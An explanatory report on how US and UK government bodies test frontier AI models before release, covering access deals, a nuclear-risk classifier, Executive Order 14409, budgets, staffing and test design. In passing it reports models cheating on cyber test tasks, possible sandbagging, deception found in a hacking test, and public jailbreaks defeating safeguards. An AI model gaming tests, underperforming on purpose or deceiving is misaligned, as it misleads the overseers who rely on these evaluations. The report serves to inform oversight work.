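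Meta told reporters in a statement, quoted by Quartz (2026), that it was working through the details and hoped to sign an agreement soon. Commerce Department spokesman Ben Kass would confirm only that CAISI talks to companies about voluntary agreements.

Meta had already released its newest model, Muse Spark, in April. The company had long been known for its open-weight Llama models, so it could argue that it needed a testing agreement less than its competitors did. That argument is much weaker for a company that keeps its best model closed.

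Meta staff attended the White House meeting on voluntary testing on 4 August, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Meta was one of six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September. Signing the accord did not make Meta a party to the CAISI agreement it was negotiating in June, which is a separate document.

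### How Britain lost access in September 2026

In the cases of 2023 and 2024, the developers were the ones holding back. In 2026 Britain lost access because another government intervened.

In June the United States imposed temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that essentially banned foreign users from both models, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get around the models' guardrails. Washington later lifted the restrictions, but in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

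When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, American testing bodies had received the model but UK AISI had not. It was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to add more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office did not address the omission in its reply, saying only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

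OpenAI was still cooperating with UK AISI at this point. Business Matters reported that the institute had tested the company's Astra model in the week of its release, at the start of September. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability "critical" on its own scale, so the institute had not lost access to dangerous models in general.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Donald Trump and Andy Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

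A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official also explained that the developers are American and that the White House had followed the same policy with each new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Reuters received no immediate response from the White House or either company for *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

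The official's reason has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a government might well want to repair its own networks before anyone abroad, even an ally, gets the model. But a policy covering "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra by then, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official implied.

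The request definitely kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, but it is also unclear which other models it affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the three models of 22 September too, and counts it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. However, Politico's story came out after those launches, and the reports don't establish whether UK AISI had seen any of the three beforehand. The loss would also have been smaller for models on general sale, because the institute could still test the versions sold to ordinary customers, which it could not do for Mythos 5.1.

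The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher, summarising the story, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is odd that Google DeepMind is included, since the September request reportedly went only to the other two. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal.

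Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched without a British test 40 days before the reversal was reported.

The published British memoranda don't address third-party requests of this kind. A law compelling developers to share their models with UK AISI would have given Britain a stronger claim, but it would also have left two American companies with contradictory instructions from two governments. As Reuters described it, the reversal allows developers to share models with the British before release without going against the administration, but doesn't require them to.

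## Testing with nuclear and intelligence agencies

Testers who get a model through an access agreement still need the knowledge to grade its answers. This is manageable for most subjects. Testers can run hacking code to see whether it works, and can ask a biologist to grade an answer about growing bacteria. Answers about nuclear weapons are harder to grade, because most of the people who could do it work for governments, and the law forbids them to share what they know.

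In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data", even if a private person works it out without official help. A company needs cleared staff and approved premises to hold it. An ordinary AI developer therefore cannot lawfully keep the information needed to judge whether a bomb its model described would work. Its testers might be alarmed by an impressive answer that a weapons designer would dismiss, and miss a dull sentence that solves a difficult problem.

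The grades on a model's answers can be secret too. If a weapons scientist told a company which answers were right, the company could look them up in the transcripts and learn the secrets. So the government has to run the test where the company can't see the results, and then find a way to tell the company what to fix.

### From secret tests to a classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have the best-documented arrangement of this kind. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. Its specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The specialists could ask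 questions there that they could not have entered into the public version.

After a year of this work, the two sides began to build a safeguard, which Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes. The NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators that help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they turned it into a classifier that detects worrying conversations.

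Checking the classifier raised a second problem, because Anthropic didn't want to hand its users' conversations to a national security agency. It instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some dangerous and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

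Anthropic thus learned which conversations were concerning without learning the classified reasons why. But the method can miss a dangerous question if the only sign of danger is itself classified, because the NNSA can't put that sign on the list.

### How good is the classifier?

The preliminary test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

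The classifier mislabeled 3.8% of all prompts and missed 5.2% of the dangerous ones. Since all of its errors were missed dangerous prompts, about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (0.038 / 0.052). If Anthropic scored 300 prompts, about 220 were dangerous, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance (0.99^80) of flagging none of the 80. On 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, probably far more than the number of real attempts to build a weapon. The result is encouraging, but it can't support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions.

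When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair blind test of whether the classifier works at all, but Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

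Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and objects on more basic grounds. The institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* summarises her view that the promise of protection is "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

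I think this is half right. Claude can't repeat a secret it never saw, but a capable model might combine public facts into something a weapons programme would want, or help with the unclassified engineering around a weapon. The NNSA's specialists were in a position to find out whether Claude can do either. Anthropic's account describes the safeguard that followed from their tests but not what the model was able to do, so outsiders can't settle the argument.

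When OpenAI agreed to supply models to American national laboratories, it planned to have researchers with security clearances advise on nuclear uses, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. That agreement concerned using the models, not testing them for danger, but a developer could staff a test in the same way. A cleared employee who learned a secret still couldn't explain it to the uncleared colleagues who train the model, so the company would need something like the NNSA's list.

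A dispute that had little to do with testing later put the partnership between Anthropic and the NNSA in doubt. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, but did not say what would happen to the nuclear work (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

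Anthropic's system cards offer weak evidence that the tests stopped. The February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a heading on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear risks. However, Anthropic may simply have reorganised its risk categories.

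### Sharing the work between agencies

The NNSA specialises in nuclear weapons and is a less obvious source of expertise on nerve agents or attacks on a power grid. In November 2024 the American institute, now CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring together specialists in such areas. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the defence department (including the NSA), the energy department and ten of its laboratories, the homeland security department, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

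CAISI chairs a taskforce whose members contribute expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and red-team models together. The subjects they cover include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described CAISI as the "central hub" for testing models across the government and said the taskforce should pass its findings to national security agencies for use in their own work.

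According to the same slides, developers waive their terms of service under CAISI's agreements so that testers can jailbreak a model and probe it for security problems. Without the waiver, that testing would breach the customer contract.

The slides, though, list only hacking, chemistry and biology as national security tests. This fits a division of labour in which the NNSA handles most nuclear questions itself and CAISI covers subjects where much of the useful knowledge is public.

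Britain relies more on a single institute. When ministers renamed UK AISI, they said it would draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. Because UK AISI is part of the government, it can receive secret advice from the centre and from the defence ministry's science laboratory more easily than a company could. The British government has published little about how such advice changes particular tests, and nothing as detailed as Anthropic's account of the nuclear classifier.

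### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The taskforce left CAISI, a civilian body, at the centre of American testing, but Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the most important decision about hacking to the NSA.

The section gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how well models can hack, decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. The treasury department, the defence department (through the NSA) and the homeland security department (through CISA) led the work. NIST had only a consulting role.

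Under the Federal Register text, the NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The list does not include NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in the decision, even though it chairs a taskforce that includes the NSA.

CAISI remains responsible for unclassified tests and for the risks that the order leaves out. Designation depends only on a model's hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

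Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". They can also help the government choose those partners, which get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Congressional Research Service analysts give critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners.

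The 30 days end on the day the trusted partners get the model, but many summaries get this wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), for instance, describes the order as asking companies to share models before public release. This is true, because partners would normally get a model before the public does, but readers could easily conclude that the 30 days end on the public launch date.

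If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 May, the government's access could begin on 30 January, three months before the public launch. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access and no interval between the partners' access and the public's. It also doesn't explain how the 30 days would work for a developer that wanted to release a model to everyone at once.

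The access clause applies to covered models, but the NSA can hardly tell whether a model is covered without testing it. Some testing must therefore happen before designation, and the order does not specify how long this testing may take or whether that time counts towards the 30 days.

Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm advising companies on the order, pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet a secret threshold. It also warned that companies can come to feel obliged to join a voluntary scheme, and that foreign developers may hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency. Few governments would want their leading AI company to send its unreleased model to a foreign intelligence agency.

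### The framework nobody outside has read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Officials kept the text private and would not say who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

Large developers had better information than smaller ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House the week before the announcement to discuss details of the tests and the company's upcoming models, according to Rozen. The White House then previewed the framework for selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller firms and open-source developers were mostly left out.

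If the framework applies only to closed models, as Axios reported, there was less reason to invite developers that release their weights. But a small company with a closed model would still want to know what the NSA might ask of it, and its larger competitors could already be preparing for those requests.

In a September letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) links a lawsuit against federal agencies to allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption and the manipulation of AI systems. The allegations are not evidence that officials have done this, but secrecy makes it difficult for them to show that they haven't.

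The unpublished details include the hacking tests, the threshold, the form in which the NSA reports results, and the criteria for trusted partners. The order also calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the government's use of the models, and those rules are secret too.

Little is known about how the framework has worked since August. American agencies were reviewing new models in some form by September, when the White House asked developers to let them do so before the British. It is unclear whether the agencies used the new framework or CAISI's existing agreements, and whether the NSA had designated any of the models as covered.

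Parts of the NSA lost access to Claude Mythos 5 in June, three weeks after the order gave the agency's director the power to designate models, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government also restricted Anthropic's models that month by a separate order, while another part of the government was preparing to examine the best hacking models.

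### Should the NSA set the test and also mark it?

Mingyan Liu, a policy fellow, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the order gives the NSA too large a role, because the agency helps set the benchmark and its director then decides which models meet the threshold. If the NSA designates a harmless model by mistake, the developer loses time and money. If it misses a dangerous one, the model may be released without the protections it needs. Outside experts would not be in a position to catch either error.

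Liu also thinks this could discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme, since they can't check whether the NSA treats competitors alike. The criticism slightly overstates the NSA's control of the benchmark, because the treasury and homeland security departments share responsibility for it. But the NSA probably knows far more about hacking than the treasury does, and its view is likely to have the most influence.

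Liu proposes having federally funded research centres do the testing. These are non-profit bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that already do classified work for the government. The agencies would still write the benchmark. A developer would give its model to one of the centres, which would test it in an isolated environment, keep full logs, and report the result as above the threshold, below it, or undetermined. The director of the NSA would make the final decision using that report. The Federation of American Scientists memo puts the cost at roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

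The plan would probably catch technical mistakes, and a written record would make it harder for an official to ignore an awkward result. The plan offers less protection against government pressure, because the centres depend on the same agencies for funding. Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time, which matters if the work has to fit into 30 days.

I worry more about a different conflict of interest. The NSA decides whether a model is dangerous, but it also has reasons to want the model. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it. In a memorandum of 5 June, three days after the order, the president also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The secret terms on government use may deal with this conflict, perhaps by requiring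 the NSA to report flaws it finds during a test, but outsiders can't check.

There are still good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become meaningless. If it published the threshold, a company could adjust a model to score just below it. The tasks might also reveal unrepaired flaws or American spies' methods.

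The argument is even weaker for hacking than for nuclear weapons. No law automatically makes knowledge of software flaws secret, and developers publish a lot about their own tests. Anthropic's September system card, for example, reports results on four named hacking tests, including one that uses the Firefox browser. An outside expert could judge much of the NSA's work without seeing any secrets.

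The reasons for hiding the tasks don't apply to the rules around them. The White House could publish time limits, the terms on which the NSA may use a model, and a way for developers to challenge a designation. It could also publish the criteria for trusted partners, which Liu wants NIST to write after public comment. Liu cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership that CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear rules for membership. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join.

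## Staff, computing power and time

An agency can do little with access to a model and the secrets needed to judge its answers if it has nobody free to run the tests. Even a narrow test takes several specialists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile of UK AISI, describes four experts trying to get one chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. A full review needs similar teams for hacking, chemistry and safeguards, plus engineers to keep the test systems running.

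### What each institute has

UK AISI's budget was £66 million a year as of June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's website, or about $89 million at October's exchange rate. The government has since promised it another £120 million but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The new money would nearly triple the annual budget if spent in one year, but would increase it by less than half if spread over four.

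CAISI is much smaller. For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI, of which up to $10 million could go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's working budget at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Britain spends six to nine times as much, depending on whether one counts the loan. The White House asked for $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but in November 2026 an Associated Press story on ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million.

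By July 2026 UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the science department's annual report to Parliament (DSIT, 2026). IFP's figures allow only a rough estimate of CAISI's staff. IFP assumes a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. The real number could be higher if other agencies lend staff.

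The British institute has priority access to public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. They are most useful for testing open-weight models and for the institute's own experiments. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so testing depends on how many requests the developer allows and who pays for them.

Those requests are becoming a serious expense. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year, but it budgets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or a little under $6 million, which looks low given UK AISI's warning.

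The developers can afford far more than the testing institutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British biosecurity laboratory, separate from UK AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is three times UK AISI's total budget for one year. The credits cost the developers less than their face value, since the developers set the price, but no testing institute could make a comparable offer.

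### Hiring people who could work for a developer

Most people who know how to test a frontier model could also get a job at a company that builds one, for more money. The top of the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025. IFP thinks CAISI's scientists and engineers need pay at or above that level, and that senior researchers would need more, which NIST can offer only under special pay rules. Britain has the same difficulty. DSIT advertised a salary of £174k for a director general who would oversee UK AISI, AI regulation, online safety and a team of 500, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Researchers several levels below would ordinarily earn less.

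Hiring speed matters as well as pay. Candidates in this field expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission ensures that British officials are hired through fair and open competition, which takes much longer. UK AISI asked the commission for help in 2024.

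The law lets the commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The commission and the institute tried out "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people within limits on the type of role and the recruitment method. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report on its use of the scheme. The commission later raised the number of exceptions allowed and offered the approach to other public bodies.

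The scheme seems to have worked, since UK AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google. But a better candidate may never hear of a job that the institute doesn't advertise, and exceptions last only for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing, appointed in April 2025 for 24 months. Unless that appointment is extended, the institute will need a new head of testing in spring 2027.

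To grant security clearance, vetting officers have to check a candidate's past, which is harder when the candidate has recently moved from abroad, as many AI researchers have. An institute can start new staff on unclassified work, but they can't help with the classified parts of a test until the checks are finished.

Both institutes have also lost senior people. UK AISI's website still listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but he has since left that post. The institute was looking for a new research head in mid-2026, according to its *Chief Research Officer* advertisement. Meanwhile, the new Burnham government broke up DSIT, the institute's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", as Computer Weekly reported in July.

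CAISI has had no permanent director since July, and other staff have left. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report by The Information. If CAISI has around 43 people, the move would take about one in 14 of them and leave fewer experienced people to supervise its tests.

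### Why time runs out first

A larger budget can pay for more testers next year. It can't add a week before a launch that a developer has already scheduled.

The little public information on how long tests actually last suggests they are often short. OpenAI had reportedly cut some testing from months to days by 2025. UK AISI tested the company's Astra model in the week of its release in September 2026, though testing may have started earlier. The institute's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for automated tests alone. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service warns that even the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 could be too short to find some risks.

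Model launches come in clusters, so testing them is harder for a hundred people than the average of roughly one a month (thirty in about two and a half years) suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models in about three weeks in September 2026, three of them on the same day. The shared date may have been a coincidence, but a developer whose rival is about to launch has an obvious reason not to wait for a government report. An institute that wanted three weeks with each model would have had to test several at once, with the same specialists.

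### An illustrative test

The following example covers one subject, hacking. Apart from IFP's estimate of staff costs, all the numbers are invented.

Four testers have 40 tasks. They test a version of the model with reduced safeguards and then the version the developer plans to release, giving each version 10 attempts at each task. That makes 40 × 10 × 2 = 800 attempts. At $50 per attempt, running the model costs $40,000.

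The 800 attempts take four hours each on average, and the developer allows 25 at a time, so the runs take 800 × 4 ÷ 25 = 128 hours, or just over five days of continuous running. A person then needs 15 minutes to read each transcript, so reading all 800 takes 200 hours, or 10 working days if each of the four testers reads for five hours a day.

| Stage | With 30 days | With five days |
|---|---|---|
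| Set-up | 4 working days, including tuning on separate tasks | 1 day, reusing the last model's settings |
| Runs | 800 attempts in six days, including a weekend | 280 attempts in two days and nights |
| Reading | All 800 transcripts in 10 working days | 80 transcripts in 1 day |
| Writing up | 4 working days | 1 day |
| Cost of running the model | $40,000 | $14,000 |

The longer test takes all 22 working days in a 30-day period that starts on a Monday. By IFP's figure, four people cost about $140,000 for that time, more than three times as much as the model. If the testers follow UK AISI's warning and let the model work much longer on each task, the model can cost more than the staff. At $500 an attempt, the runs cost $400,000.

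With five days, the testers drop the release version and learn nothing about its safeguards. They also cut the attempts per task from 10 to seven. If the model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once falls from 40% to 30%. They leave 200 of the 280 transcripts unread. IFP points out that testers need to read a model's working to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Testers who skip this reading can also mistake a crashed test machine for a weak model.

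Even 30 days is too short to accommodate a change of plan. If the developer sends a new version on day 15, the testers have 12 working days left for runs, reading and writing that took 18 the first time. They can repeat a few tasks and hope that the rest of their results still hold. A study with human participants would not fit into either schedule.

### Ways to do more with less

Sharing automated tests among several institutes is the remedy that needs the fewest resources. It shortens set-up, and testers can repeat everything when a new version of a model arrives. A second model could also read the transcripts overnight and pass the strange ones to a person. However, institutes that use the same tests have the same blind spots, and developers have more chances to train on the questions. IFP expects a set of tests to last many years before it needs major changes. That seems optimistic for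 hacking, because IFP itself describes a sudden jump in ability with Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Contractors can help when several models arrive at once. IFP's proposal would spend 10% of the staff and overhead budget on contracts and grants, and it lists borrowing staff from other agencies as a stopgap. But contractors need clearance for secret work, and they may also be testing models for the developers or hoping to. When a contract ends, the institute loses much of what the contractor learned about the model.

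An institute could also test fewer subjects. IFP would put few CAISI staff on general ability tests, since industry already does those well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that emphasizing pre-release testing less would free up capacity at UK AISI, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. They would prefer that the institute not become a research funder, although it already gives out grants. Cutting grants or general tests seems fairly safe, but dropping a dangerous subject is riskier because the institute would lose the specialists who might notice when models suddenly improve at it.

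Computing credits from developers are attractive because they cost taxpayers nothing. In the example, they would save $40,000, or $400,000 with longer attempts, but they would not reduce the time spent reading. They work only on the donor's models and would make an institute more dependent on that developer's goodwill.

Larger budgets avoid that dependence. IFP's $84 million estimate for CAISI is close to what UK AISI already gets, and Congressman Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed in January 2026 that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and OpenAI has also asked for more. Executive Order 14409, however, relies on existing appropriations.

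NIST could provide some of the money itself. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money from NIST's other work. IFP also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could help pay for fellowships and partnerships at CAISI. Unless the foundation's rules barred them, donors could include companies whose models CAISI tests.

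Obernolte's separate bill would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. A House committee advanced it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If it passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money in a spending bill.

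## Running a test before release, step by step

Before a developer gives an institute access to a model, the testers choose which risks to test for, build the tasks and try them on older models. They spend the short access period getting the best performance they can from the new model, running it repeatedly, and working out why it succeeded or failed.

### Before the model arrives

The mandate lists risks but doesn't specify how testers should divide a week between hacking and biology. They can check many subjects quickly or examine one thoroughly. Quick checks make sense for a modest update. But if the developer expects a big improvement in one area, a shallow look at everything wastes much of the testers' time.

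Testers can also miss a danger by looking for it only in the test designed for it. In 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute listed the ability to deceive people under "autonomous systems". Two years later, its most alarming example of deception came from a routine hacking test not designed to detect it.

Testers then need a baseline, because a score of 60% means little on its own. The AI Security Institute grades its short hacking tasks by the kind of person who could do them, from a data analyst who knows little about security to a specialist. A minister can understand such a result without knowing the tasks.

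Comparing a new model with older ones takes more care, because testers keep changing their methods. They usually cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that a model can use in each attempt. If the old model had 2.5 million tokens and the new one has 50 million, some of the apparent progress comes from the higher cap. In work published in 2026, UK AISI found that raising the caps changed how fast the whole field seemed to be advancing. Testers can avoid this problem by rerunning the older models under the new conditions, but this costs money and is tempting to skip.

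The AI Security Institute made a fairer comparison in its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview. On its harder hacking puzzles, it gave every model up to 50 million tokens per run and averaged the results of about five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Building the tasks can take months. Short tasks are easy to run and score, so testers can use many of them. One UK AISI set has 70, with five attempts at each. But short tasks leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute started by adapting public puzzles but found them too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing defenders' monitoring, so it began building its own cyber ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

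A common fault in test tasks is that a model can get the answer in an unintended way, such as by finding it in a file someone forgot to delete. Success then does not show that the model can break into a system. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A task may also have no proper solution, which makes a capable model look weak. Later that month, the institute found that such tasks may also push a model towards worse behaviour.

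### Once the testers have the model

Testers first connect the model to its tools and tune their methods. They have to decide how much effort is enough, since there is no natural place to stop. If they stop at a convenient token budget and report the result as the limit of the model's ability, they have mostly measured the effect of the budget. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting it.

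Testers then run each task repeatedly. More runs of one task give a more reliable success rate, while more tasks give a broader picture, and testers rarely have time for both. With so few runs, it is easy to read too much into the results. In April, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version completed it in six of 10. A model with an unchanging 45% chance of success would score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often, so the six successes alone don't establish that the later version was better. It probably was, since it also solved a second range, an industrial control system, that no earlier model had beaten.

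Testers then have to read the transcripts, or at least choose which ones to read. They tend to start with the failures, hoping to find a broken tool they can fix. They need to read the successes just as carefully, because a model that cheated gets the same score as one that solved the task properly.

Experts use the results to judge the risk. For hacking, they ask how closely the simulated network resembles real ones, what kind of attacker would benefit, and whether that attacker could have managed without the model. Every simulation is imperfect, and experts can err by treating one as the real world or by dismissing every result because of the imperfections.

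Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. They can send an early but incomplete warning, or a complete report that may arrive too late to affect the launch. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November, and the institute published its technical report on 1 December. Anything the testers wanted OpenAI to consider before launch therefore had to reach the company within days. Early or late, the feedback also needs to specify the model version and which safeguards were on.

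### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share access, research and staff. They published two joint tests that year, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that Claude far outperformed other models in biological research, engineering and reasoning. The biology result depended partly on the tools testers supplied. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that Claude matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences when it had access to bioinformatics software. Testers who had only asked it questions could have missed this ability.

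In most cases, jailbreaks that anyone could find online defeated the model's safeguards. According to the Center for AI Policy, the testers said this result fitted earlier research on the weaknesses of other AI systems. It is therefore a reason for concern about the whole industry. It doesn't justify ranking Claude below its competitors, although Raconteur's description of Claude's protections as "less robust" suggests that other models did better.

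OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, yet Raconteur reports that it did worse than the company's older GPT-4o in general reasoning and coding, and about the same in biological research. The testers also had reliability and tooling problems specific to o1. If a model keeps mishandling its tools, it may score low only because the testers have not yet found a way to make them work together.

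Unusually, these two reports named the models. Raconteur also describes tests of 22 anonymous models, with 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or get the models to do something illicit. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts, and every model was vulnerable. Anonymity may make developers more willing to take part, but customers can learn only that safeguards are generally weak, not which product to avoid.

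### Zero Energy

Two years after those tests, UK AISI was using much harder ones. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examines whether models can find and exploit a way through a company network when nobody has planted one. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber range for the test, called Zero Energy. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

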